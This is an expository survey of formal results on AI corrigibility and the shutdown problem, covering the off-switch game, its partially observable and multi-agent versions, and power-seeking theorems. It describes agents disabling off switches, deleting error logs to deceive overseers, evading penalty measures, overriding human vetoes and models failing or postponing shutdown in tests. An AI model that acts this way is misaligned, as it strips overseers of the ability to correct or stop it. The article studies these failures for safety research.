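# Observation assumptions in formal results on corrigibility and shutdown

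## The shutdown problem and the ways observation can fail

Corrigibility is an AI agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting it, steering it or deceiving the people who decide on it. The shutdown problem, one part of corrigibility, is how to design an agent that stops when people tell it to, leaves that decision to them, and otherwise pursues its goal competently. Most of the theory uses small mathematical models with one agent, one human and one shutdown button.

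Some of these models have yielded reassuring theorems, which show that under stated conditions an agent waits for a human's approval, gains nothing by influencing the button, or changes the world little. Many of the proofs assume accurate observation. They require that the human sees what the agent is about to do, that the agent sees that the button is down, or that a penalty reflects what really happened. People and machines often observe wrongly, and a capable agent may be able to control what people see. It therefore matters where a proof uses accurate observation and how much of its conclusion holds without it.

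### Why most goals favour staying on

An agent can't pursue its goal after it is shut down. Suppose a delivery robot scores one point per parcel, expects to deliver 100 more parcels if it keeps running, and estimates a 30% chance of being shut down before it sets out. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected score is 70. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as five deliveries, its expected score is 95. The same reasoning applies to goals other than delivering parcels, and it doesn't assume that the robot wants to live.

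Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes self-preservation as perhaps the most obvious "convergent instrumental goal", meaning a goal that helps achieve a very wide range of final goals. The idea goes back at least to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to turn it off unless its designers took special care. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes Omohundro's passage as a compact illustration of the whole shutdown problem.

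Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this as a theorem. They fix the environment, leave the goal open, and ask which behaviour is best under most goals. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. Suppose the agent could instead settle in either of two other states, and each of the three states has a different reward. Three given rewards can be assigned to the states in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them. The more such states the agent can reach by staying on, the smaller the share of assignments that favour shutdown. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

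The count gives every reshuffling of the rewards equal weight, but designers do not choose goals that way. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance. But in a passage that Clark quotes, Gallow declines to give "better than even odds" to choices that promote the agent's survival. Tarsney sees some truth in the convergence claim but doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human wishes, and that a request to stop is itself evidence that carrying on would be harmful.

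These objections concern how often agents will resist shutdown and how bad that would be. They do not remove the incentive to resist for an agent that, like the parcel robot, can better achieve its goal by continuing to run. That seems reason enough to want a proof that an agent has no such incentive.

### The corrigibility criteria

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) set the terms for most later work. It informally lists four requirements for a corrigible agent. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report that they are broken. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

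The formal version concerns a single button. The programmers have a utility function U_N, a first and possibly flawed attempt at stating their goals, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the pressing.
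3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the pressing.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

In the model, the agent takes an action a₁, makes one observation o, and then takes a second action a₂. The probability of each observation, p(o; a₁), depends on the first action, and the button counts as pressed if o falls in a set called Press. The model therefore has a symbol for the press signal, which is what the agent observes of the command, but none for the programmers' act of pressing the button. The first desideratum is worded in terms of a button, but its formal version refers to the agent's observation.

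The informal criteria ban deception in general, but the formal desiderata cover it only where it changes the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues considered adding a penalty for deception to the agent's utility function, but rejected the idea. They argued that an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers would search for ways to do so that the penalty's definition misses, and they wanted an agent with no reason to search. None of the utility functions they examined met all five desiderata. Eight years later, Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) found that no algorithm had yet met the informal criteria across plausible toy examples.

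### States, observations and beliefs

A *state* is the full description of the world that, together with the actions taken, determines what happens next and how good it is. The standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). A *policy* is a rule that maps what a party has observed to what it does. In an MDP, the agent observes the state itself. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the agent as having "complete and perfect perceptual abilities".

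A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that. It adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent now acts on a *belief*, a probability distribution over states given what it has observed. After each action and observation it updates the belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

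The denominator only makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a corridor of four squares, with the goal on the third. The robot can tell whether it is on the goal but can't tell the other squares apart. When it tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If a wall blocks the move, the robot stays where it is. The robot is equally likely to start on any of the three non-goal squares. It moves east and sees no goal. The last column of the table changes only the sensor, which now misses the goal half the time, and the robot knows this.

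| Square | Before | After moving east | After seeing no goal | Same, with the faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.360 |
| 3 (goal) | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.360 |

A robot that knows about the fault ends up less certain, but its probabilities are correct. A robot that has the same fault without knowing it computes the probabilities in the fourth column. It is then sure that it is not on the goal, and it is wrong one time in five. As Kaelbling and colleagues state, beliefs match the true probabilities only when the model of the sensor is correct.

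Shutdown involves at least two observers, the human and the agent. Each receives its own observations, forms its own beliefs and may have private information, meaning observations the other has not made.

### Five assumptions about observation

Proofs about shutdown and control make up to five different assumptions about who sees what. Any of them can fail while the others hold.

Many proofs assume that the human sees the state, or at least everything about it that the agent sees. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out that almost all earlier analysis of shutdown made this assumption, including the original off-switch game, in which an agent can wait for a human to approve its action or switch it off. The assumption fails, for example, when a user who wants some files deleted approves a script because she cannot tell that it works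 only on a newer operating system than hers and will crash her computer.

Every proof set in an MDP makes the separate assumption that the agent sees the state. This assumption fails when the agent has read the script correctly but does not know which operating system the computer runs. Turner and colleagues proved their shutdown-avoidance theorem under this assumption and left partially observable environments to future work.

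Proofs also usually assume that a command reaches the agent as the human gave it, so that the press signal always matches the human's act. This fails when an agent mistakes an engineer's order to stop for an outsider's trick and carries on. Of the five failures, this one has the most direct recent evidence. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and tested how seven current models responded. On a set of command-line tasks, with no means of checking who had sent the request, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop 47.5% of the time and Fable 5 23.0%. The researchers then hid a similar order inside data files that the models read while working, where the right response is to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on 26 of 32 such orders, Fable 5 on one and Qwen on none. Models that obeyed real requests generally obeyed planted ones too. A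 tool for verifying signatures reduced failures to stop for six of the seven models on the command-line tasks, to 11.7% for Qwen and zero for Fable 5. In practice, therefore, the assumption that "the agent observes the button" depends in large part on an authenticated channel.

Some results assume that the human knows the agent's policy, including what it will do in situations that have not yet come up. In defining vigilance, for example, Carey and Everitt judge the human's requests against the agent's actual policy, past and future. Even if the human sees the present state perfectly, this assumption fails when an agent behaves well throughout testing, the human lets it run because of that record, and it behaves differently after release.

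The remaining assumption is that the score or penalty is calculated from the true state. This fails, for example, when a penalty for deleting files counts entries in a log and the agent deletes files in a way the log doesn't record. Training on human ratings has the same weakness. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that when raters see only part of what happened, this training favours whatever looks best to them. The resulting policies inflate the raters' impression of the work, spend effort on looking good, or both.

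### Gaps and deception

Some gaps in observation exist regardless of what the agent does. For example, a camera may not cover a corner, or a log may record only some kinds of error. In deception, by contrast, the agent chooses the signal and benefits from the false belief that the signal produces. An agent can deceive by withholding a message as well as by sending a false one.

The two do different amounts of damage. Suppose one job in ten goes wrong, and the log shows an error in 80% of the bad jobs and in none of the good ones. A good job is worth 1, a bad one −19, and a stopped one 0, so the human should stop any job whose chance of being bad exceeds 5%. After a clean log that chance is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2%. The human therefore lets jobs with clean logs run and stops the rest, gaining 0.52 per job on average even though the log misses a fifth of the bad jobs.

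If the agent deletes every error message, every log is clean, and a clean log leaves the chance of a bad job at 10%. A human who knows about the deletions stops every job and gains nothing. A human who doesn't know still thinks a clean log means a 2% risk, lets every job run, and loses 1 per job. The lost information therefore lowers the human's payoff by 0.52 per job, and the false belief about how the logs are produced lowers it by a further 1.

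A POMDP can represent both cases, because the observation function already depends on the action. With a fixed gap, the human can learn the log's error rate once and keep using it. With deception, however, the error rate depends on the agent's policy, so the human has to know that policy to interpret the log. A proof that tolerates noise in the human's observations may therefore still fail when the agent controls the noise.

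### Mistaken values and irrational choice

A shutdown can also go wrong when the agent and the human both observe everything correctly. Either may have the wrong goal, or may have the right goal and still choose badly. The models represent observation, goals and choice separately, as the belief, the utility function, and the rule that turns the two into an action. Garber and colleagues deliberately isolate failures of observation by assuming that the human is rational, that the human and the agent share a payoff, that human feedback carries no payoff penalty, and that both know the rules of the game. Because the payoff is shared, conflicting goals cannot be the reason an agent in their model avoids shutdown.

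Real failures have a mix of causes. In recorded developer sessions, Biyani and colleagues' seven models failed to comply with 1.4% of requests, and a separate model sorted the reasons they gave. In 20.7% of those failures, the stated reason was doubt that the request was genuine, which is a mistake of observation. In 25.8%, it was that the task came first, which looks like a matter of values. In another 18.5%, the model agreed to stop but then issued the command for postponing, which is best described as a slip. Stated reasons are weak evidence of real ones, but 60.8% of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed the request, and better observation of the command would not have prevented those.

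### What a guarantee is

In this literature, a guarantee is a conclusion about optimal or learned behaviour under listed premises. Turner and colleagues' theorem is a good example, though its conclusion is unwelcome. Its premises are a finite MDP, an agent that sees the state, and a policy that is exactly optimal for long-run average reward. Under these premises, the policy avoids shutdown for most reward functions. The theorem does not cover a trained system that is good at its task but not optimal.

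In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) moved from optimal to learned behaviour, which required new premises. One of them, as Thorstad reconstructs the argument, is that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. Thorstad finds this implausible because current systems apply what they have learned to new situations. If that is right, the theorem is still valid, but we can conclude little from it about those systems.

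The same goes for the reassuring theorems. When an observation premise fails, the conclusion is unproved but not necessarily false. A weaker conclusion may follow from the remaining premises, or there may be a counterexample in which the agent resists shutdown. Finding out which requires checking the step of the proof that uses the premise.

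## The off-switch game when the human sees everything

The off-switch game is a good first case because its proof is only a few lines long and one step depends on what the human sees. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have a reason to keep its off switch working. They concluded that it would if it were unsure what the human wants and treated the human's decision as evidence about it.

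### The game and its payoffs

The agent has one action in mind. Let u be the value of that action to the human, which may be positive or negative, and let shutdown be worth 0. The agent doesn't know u but has a belief about it. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. The payoff is u.
- It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can wait. It tells the human what it proposes to do, and the human either approves, for a payoff of u, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

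The agent and the human receive the same payoff. Acting is worth E[u], the agent's expectation of the action's value u. If the human approves an action of value u with probability π(u), waiting is worth E[π(u)·u].

A rational human approves when u is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. The product π(u)·u is then u for good actions and 0 for bad ones, which is max(u, 0). So:

value of waiting = E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

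The inequality holds because max(u, 0) is never below either u or 0. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the agent assigns some probability to u being positive and some to u being negative. Its margin over the next best option is the expected harm that the human's vetoes prevent or the expected benefit that the human's approvals let through, whichever is smaller.

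If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, taking it immediately has an expected value of 7. Deferring to the human has an expected value of 9, because the human blocks the action in the bad case. The agent therefore gains 2 by deferring, even though it is 90% sure that the action is good.

### The step that needs an informed human

When the proof replaces π(u)·u with max(u, 0), it relies on the human knowing u and deciding based on its true value rather than a guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this part of the model crucial and work out what happens without it. If the human approves with a fixed probability p regardless of u, the decision carries no information about u, and waiting is worth p·E[u]. That lies between 0 and E[u], so it can't beat the better of acting and switching off. In the example, waiting for a human who flips a coin is worth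 3.5, half the value of acting.

The rules of the game include two other assumptions about observation. The agent truthfully describes its plan and carries out only that plan, so the human knows the relevant part of its policy. A command to switch off also always takes effect. But the proof doesn't require the agent to see the state. The inequality is the same whether the agent is unsure of u because it doesn't know the human's tastes or because it doesn't know the facts.

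Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention unequal information in a footnote, but only the case where the agent lacks a fact that the human has, and so may plan something the human knows to be disastrous. Their result covers that case well. They list the human's uncertainty about the agent's plans as one of the complications left for later work.

### Humans who make mistakes

Suppose the human judges the action correctly with probability q, whether it is good or bad. In the example, waiting is now worth

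0.9 · q · 10 + 0.1 · (1 − q) · (−20) = 11q − 2.

Acting is still worth 7, so the agent waits only if q is at least 9/11, or about 82%. If the human is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth only 6.8, so on these numbers the agent is correct to override the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, and argue that such a car should not offer its passenger a way to turn it off.

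Mistaken vetoes and mistaken approvals lead to different losses. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a human who approves good actions with probability g and vetoes bad ones with probability v. In the example, waiting is worth 9g − 2(1 − v). Acting is better when 9(1 − g) exceeds 2v, that is, when the loss from mistaken vetoes outweighs the harm that correct vetoes prevent. The agent should therefore wait for a human who never blocks a good action, even if she catches only one bad action in fifty, but not for one who catches every bad action and blocks a quarter of the good ones. An agent that expects its action to be good loses more when the human is too cautious than when she is too lax.

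Wängberg and colleagues model a human who is right with probability p as a perfectly rational player who maximises u with probability p and −u otherwise. They argue that this covers every kind of irrationality, because a person with two options can only go wrong by picking the worse one. The agent's best move then depends on five numbers: the probability that u is positive, the average size of u when it is positive and when it is negative, and the human's reliability in each case. The human still observes u, and the agent doesn't.

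Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a smoother model, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Their "noisily rational" human approves with probability

π(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. They combined this with a normal (Gaussian) belief, with mean μ and variance σ². Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact boundary for that case. The agent does at least as well by waiting as by anything else if and only if

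|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

When μ is positive, acting beats switching off, so the proof compares waiting with acting (a symmetry argument handles negative μ). The expected value of waiting minus that of acting is −E[u / (e^(u/β) + 1)]. Taking out a factor of e^(−u/2β) leaves the odd function u / (e^(u/2β) + e^(−u/2β)). Multiplying a normal density by e^(−u/2β) gives, up to a positive constant, another normal density with the same variance and mean μ − σ²/(2β). The average of the odd function under this density has the same sign as the new mean, or is zero if that mean is zero, so acting beats waiting exactly when μ is greater than σ²/(2β).

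Suppose β is 5, so that the human wrongly approves an action worth −5 about 27% of the time and one worth −20 about 2% of the time. An agent with μ = 8 and σ = 10 has a threshold of 10, and it waits because μ is below that. If learning then reduces σ to 5 and leaves μ at 8, the agent acts without asking, because halving σ divides the threshold by four, to 2.5. An agent that defers because it is uncertain will therefore soon stop deferring as it learns, unless the human is close to infallible.

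In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the agent less certain than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value of the game, which peaked when the agent's uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian update. The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. They also note that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about u in their model. An agent with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

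### Misreading the situation and lacking information

Nothing in these formulas records why the human errs. One person may see the situation correctly and choose wrongly one time in ten. Another may always choose sensibly but misread the situation one time in ten. Both have the same π(u), so the agent treats them alike. More generally, suppose the human receives a signal h with probability P(h | u) and approves with probability d(h). Then

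π(u) = Σₕ P(h | u) · d(h),

which is once again a function of u alone. The results on human error therefore already cover a human with noisy observations, so long as the noise depends only on u and the human's rule for responding to signals is fixed.

They don't cover information that only the agent has. If the agent decides whether to wait based on something the human hasn't seen, a sensible human will take into account what its waiting reveals. Her approval rate then depends on the agent's policy, so nobody can write down π(u) in advance. This problem doesn't arise in the original game, because a human who knows u has nothing to learn from the agent.

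Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that has detected a failing shelf bracket, which makes a fast retrieval worth −840 instead of +430. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. The retrieval's expected value to her is +49, and she lets it go ahead unless she understands the robot's question as a warning. She makes the best choice given what she knows, with no noise in her judgement, but whether that choice is right depends on how she interprets the question.

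### Disobedience and a mistaken agent

In the original game the human's veto is final, but *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The agent sees the state and the order but doesn't know θ, the weights that the human gives to the features of an outcome. The human knows θ and chooses each order in light of the current state.

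"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible agent follows every order if and only if the human is rational. A rational human's order rules out every θ under which another action would be better, so the order is the best choice under every θ that remains. If the human sometimes errs, an agent that infers θ from the whole sequence of orders can outperform one that simply obeys. In the long run, it follows an order only when that order is the best one available. This extends the result on human error to many rounds and still assumes an informed human.

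Milli and colleagues also simulated agents with incorrect models. An agent whose model left out features that the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant extra features did much less damage and made the agent more obedient. A missing feature works much like a blind spot, because the human reacts to something the agent doesn't register and the agent attributes her orders to noise. As a safeguard, they had the agent obey the first ten orders and check how often its own estimate, fitted to a single order, would have led it to choose the same action. An agent with a good model should agree almost every time, so an agent that agreed less often went on obeying.

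*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) extends the model of Milli and colleagues by adding a chance that the agent's reward function contains a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models in which an agent learns a human's goal by interacting with her. In Carey's model, the human observes every state before giving an order, so limited observation is not the problem.

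In the basic example, one route is worth 1. The other is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the agent value the second route at 2 or 54. Both values are above 1, so the faulty agent takes that route whatever the human says and whatever it learns. In 5% of games, it takes the route when the true value is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No game yields more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the human gives.

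Adding an off switch along the second route makes no difference. The faulty agent calculates that shutdown is never the best choice and assumes that the human makes rare mistakes, so it can only interpret a shutdown order as a mistake. Hard-wiring the agent to obey shutdown orders does help, because the human can then order the safe route first and shutdown second, for an average of 0.9. But if the agent can get around the place where the switch works, the loss returns. Carey also tried rewarding the agent for shutting down, including through a simple form of utility indifference, and found the results brittle.

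Carey explains that the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and Milli don't apply here because they require the agent's belief about the human's goal to be correct. That seems right for Milli's result, but the original game depends a little less on correct beliefs. The inequality E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0) holds even if the agent's belief is wrong. An agent that believes the human is infallible therefore never expects to do worse by waiting, though it is indifferent if it is certain about the sign of u.

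Once the agent allows for human error, a wrong belief about the risk of harm can make it override a human it should defer to, even if it knows how often that human is right. Suppose the agent in the +10 or −20 example puts the risk of harm at 1% when it is really 10%. It then values acting at 9.7 and waiting at 10.1q − 0.2, where q is the probability that the human is right. It therefore waits only for a human who is right at least 98% of the time, and overrides one who is right 95% of the time. Waiting for that human is really worth 8.45 and acting is worth 7, so the agent's overconfidence loses it 1.45 per decision.

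### When asking has a cost

The original game has no penalty for waiting, but in practice a question takes up someone's time. If each question lowers the payoff by c, waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)] − c, and the agent asks only when c is smaller than the advantage waiting would otherwise have. In the running example, a question that lowers the payoff by more than 2 isn't worth asking, even if the human is rational and sees everything. If the human can err and each question lowers the payoff by 1, the agent waits only for someone who is right at least 10 times in 11.

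This isn't obviously a fault, since an assistant that asked before filing each email would be useless. The expected harm from each unchecked action is also at most c, provided that the agent's belief is correct. When the agent expects its action to be good, the margin equals the expected harm that a perfect veto would prevent, so the agent skips the question only if that harm is no greater than c. But this limit applies to each action separately, so the expected harm over a thousand unchecked actions can reach 1,000c.

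The game is also ambiguous because it treats acting without asking and disabling the off switch as the same move. An agent that skips a question to save time may still stop when someone tells it to, so the argument that asking takes time shows only that the agent will ask less often.

### Several agents and one informed human

Later work has added agents to the game but kept the informed human. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) study two agents that can each choose between two actions or ask the human to choose. They doubt that a real human would understand an AI system's model of the world, so they give the human a fixed strategy instead of making her a strategic player. But their human still "knows which game is being played", which the agents do not, and her only error is that she sometimes chooses against her own preference.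 In some of their cases, an agent became more willing to ask as the human became less rational, which can't happen with a single agent.

Agrawal and colleagues also assume a human who observes the true utilities and chooses noisily. They ask whether agents that would each defer when alone still defer together. In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, each with a variance of 1, and β is 1. The threshold for a single agent is then 0.5. If the other agent is off, each prefers to wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 and acting is worth 0.48.

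When both agents are active, the only stable outcome in which neither randomises is that both launch without asking. If the first agent waits, the human may run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Launching its own campaign removes that possibility, and the same reasoning applies to the other agent. If the second agent launches, the first expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting.

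They trace the failure to how the two actions combine. If the joint value is simply u₁ + u₂, the other agent's contribution cancels out of every comparison, and two agents that would each defer alone also defer together. A small departure from this sum can change that. Suppose running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15. An agent that values its own campaign at 0.4 then counts its contribution as 0.55 when the other agent acts. This is above the threshold, so it stops deferring.

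All of this depends on human error. A rational human who sees the true utilities picks the best outcome still available. Waiting keeps available every outcome that acting or switching off would lead to, so it is never worse than either, whatever the agents believe and however their actions combine. The inequality from the original proof also holds for two agents, and it still depends on what the human knows.

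### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to multiple steps. It adds a control layer to a trained agent whose behaviour is fixed. At each step, the controller chooses to play (carry out the agent's next action) or to ask, while the human chooses to trust or to oversee. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the controller asks and the human has chosen to oversee.

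The main theorem states that if a controller raises its own value by switching from asking to playing in some state, the switch can't lower the human's value. The proof assumes that the game has a shared "potential", a quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes policy. A switch that raises the controller's value therefore raises the potential too. The human's value is the potential plus a term of her own, and a further assumption guarantees that this term doesn't fall when the controller asks less, so her value can't fall. If the two players receive the same reward, both assumptions hold automatically and the theorem becomes almost trivial.

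A second theorem covers a shared reward that penalises questions, oversight and unsafe actions. If at least one pair of policies avoids unsafe actions altogether, then neither player can improve on the pair that does so with the least oversight by changing policy alone while keeping the system safe.

Overman and Bayati make a stronger assumption about the state than the original game does. They start from a fully observed MDP, and both players' policies, the rule that corrects an unsafe action, and the penalty all take the true state as input. Tong accordingly describes the model as a game under full information.

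The experiments, which involved no real people, share this feature. In a grid world with lava that the original agent had never encountered, the overseer could recognise danger but knew nothing about the goal, and picked a random safe move. Violations fell from about 15% to zero. In a second test, two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the controller and the human on tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock. Both received a description of the current state. After training, the controller asked the human 99.4% of the time in risky states and 3.9% of the time in safe ones.

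When the players share a reward but can't observe the state, part of the first theorem still holds. Both receive the same total reward, so any policy change that raises the true average for one also raises it for the other. But the guarantee no longer holds in every state. A controller that can't tell two states apart has to switch from asking to playing in both, which can raise the average while lowering the reward in one of them.

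The second theorem becomes harder to satisfy. If a square beside the lava looks the same to both players as a harmless one, they can rule out an accident only by asking and overseeing on both squares, and the overseer's correction must be safe on both. If no move is safe on both, the overseer has to shut the system down whenever it reaches a square that looks like these. If shutdown isn't available as a correction, there may be no safe pair of policies, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

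## The off-switch game when each side sees only part

Garber and colleagues keep the three moves of the original off-switch game but drop the assumption that the human knows the action's value. In their partially observable off-switch game, chance draws a state S from a prior that both players know. Before they move, the human receives an observation O_H and the agent an observation O_A. Both players receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't. In the examples below, u_o is 0, so u again stands for the value of the action.

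The state includes the human's preferences, which she observes but the agent might not. The original off-switch game is therefore the special case in which she observes everything that matters.

The agent and the human share a payoff, so each pair of policies has a single expected payoff. An *optimal policy pair* is one with the highest expected payoff, as if the players had agreed on a plan beforehand and then had to carry it out separately. Randomising can't improve on the best deterministic pair, because it only averages the payoffs of deterministic pairs.

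### The File Deletion Game

A user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent writes a script that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. Only the agent can tell which it is. Running the script has these payoffs, and each cell has probability 1/4:

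| | Legacy script | Modern script |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user learns nothing about the script from its question. On version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses, and on version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and approves. Scripts therefore run only in the bottom row, and the pair's expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

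Now suppose the agent runs legacy scripts without asking and waits with modern ones, while the user answers as before. The legacy column contributes 3 − 1 = 2. In the modern column she refuses on 1.0, which avoids the crash, and approves on 2.0 for +5. The pair earns 7/4. No other pair does better, as one can check by going through the agent's nine policies and giving the user her best reply to each:

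| | Modern: act | Modern: wait | Modern: switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy: act | 1/2 | **7/4** | 1/2 |
| Legacy: wait | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Legacy: switch off | 0 | 5/4 | 0 |

Even an agent that threw away every legacy script and asked only about modern ones would earn more than one that always asked.

The user makes no mistakes here, but her rule is backwards when the script is legacy code. She refuses on 1.0, where the script is worth +3, and approves on 2.0, where it is worth −1. With a legacy script, the agent therefore expects −1/2 from waiting, 0 from switching itself off and +1 from acting.

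The original proof breaks at the step that used max(u, 0), because the human now approves when her *expectation* of u is at least 0. An agent that always waits therefore earns

E[max(E[u | O_H], 0)],

which is at most E[max(u, 0)]. It is still at least max(E[u], 0), so part of the theorem survives. Always waiting is never worse than always acting or always switching off, whatever the human can see. In the File Deletion Game it earns 1, against 1/2 and 0. The proof no longer rules out a policy that waits after some observations and acts after others.

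The gain from such a policy is also limited, because no pair can outperform one person who sees both observations. In this game that person would run only the matching scripts and earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Requiring the agent to always wait therefore loses at most 2 − 1 = 1, which is how much the user would gain by also seeing what the agent sees. The actual loss in this game is 3/4.

If the agent can tell the user which kind of script it has written, she can make the same decisions as that person. The agent then always waits, and the pair earns 2.

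### Redundant observations

The agent's observations are *redundant* if they are independent of the state given the human's observations. This is the case, for example, if the agent sees a copy of what the human sees, part of it, or a noisy version of it. Garber and colleagues prove that when the agent's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent always waits.

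The proof starts with a human who can work out exactly what the agent saw. Under any optimal pair of policies, she can predict the agent's move. The agent can therefore always wait, and she can approve exactly when the action would have gone ahead under the original pair. The payoff is the same, so the new pair is also optimal. If the agent instead sees a noisy version of her observation, the noise carries no information about the state. The players can then do no better than if the agent saw exactly what she sees, which the first case already covers.

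The original theorem's conclusion holds under a weaker assumption, that the agent knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. The human doesn't have to know u, and both players may be badly informed. A company would meet this condition if its staff could see and understand every input its agent receives, even if nobody could be sure what the agent's actions would lead to.

The theorem is less comforting with the roles reversed. If the *human's* observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the agent never waits. Her tastes count as observations, so this condition holds only if the agent already knows everything relevant about both the facts and what she wants.

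A version of this result also applies to single observations. If the agent can tell from an observation that the human also knows what it observed, then the agent waits after that observation in some optimal pair of policies, even if it has private information in other cases.

### More information can mean less waiting

Between these extremes, one might expect a better informed human to receive more questions. With two players, "better informed" needs a careful definition. A *garbling* is a rule that turns one set of observations into another, for example by adding noise or blurring a distinction. Garber and colleagues call one arrangement of observations more informative than another if a *coordinated* garbling turns the first into the second. A coordinated garbling degrades each player's observation separately, but may use the same coin toss for both.

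The restriction matters because a garbling that mixes the two observations can raise the expected payoff. Suppose two numbers are each 1 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely, and acting is worth +2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If the human sees one number and the agent the other, the best pair of policies earns 3/4 on average. If the human learns only whether the numbers differ and the agent learns nothing, the best pair earns 1. The new observations contain less information in total, but they tell the human whether acting is worthwhile.

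When informativeness is defined by coordinated garblings, one arrangement of observations gives at least as high an expected payoff as another in every such game if and only if it is more informative. Garber and colleagues show this by applying a 2010 theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya. The result concerns only the payoff, and it is the two-player counterpart of the rule that free information never has negative expected value, to which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared their own result.

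The amount of waiting follows no such rule. In another version of the file deletion problem, the user's system is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the agent's script is equally likely to be of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the user sees only the first digit of her version number. If it is 1, running the script is worth (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −3/4 on average, so she refuses. If it is 2, she approves. The agent's best policy is to wait with both types, which earns the pair 6/6 = 1.

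Then she learns to read the full number. If the agent still always waited, she would refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1 and 2.0, and the payoff would rise to 7/6. But the agent can now do better by running type A scripts without asking, which contributes 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. It waits on type B scripts, where she blocks the −5 and approves both +3s. The payoff is then 8/6, or 4/3, so the agent waits less often now that the user is better informed.

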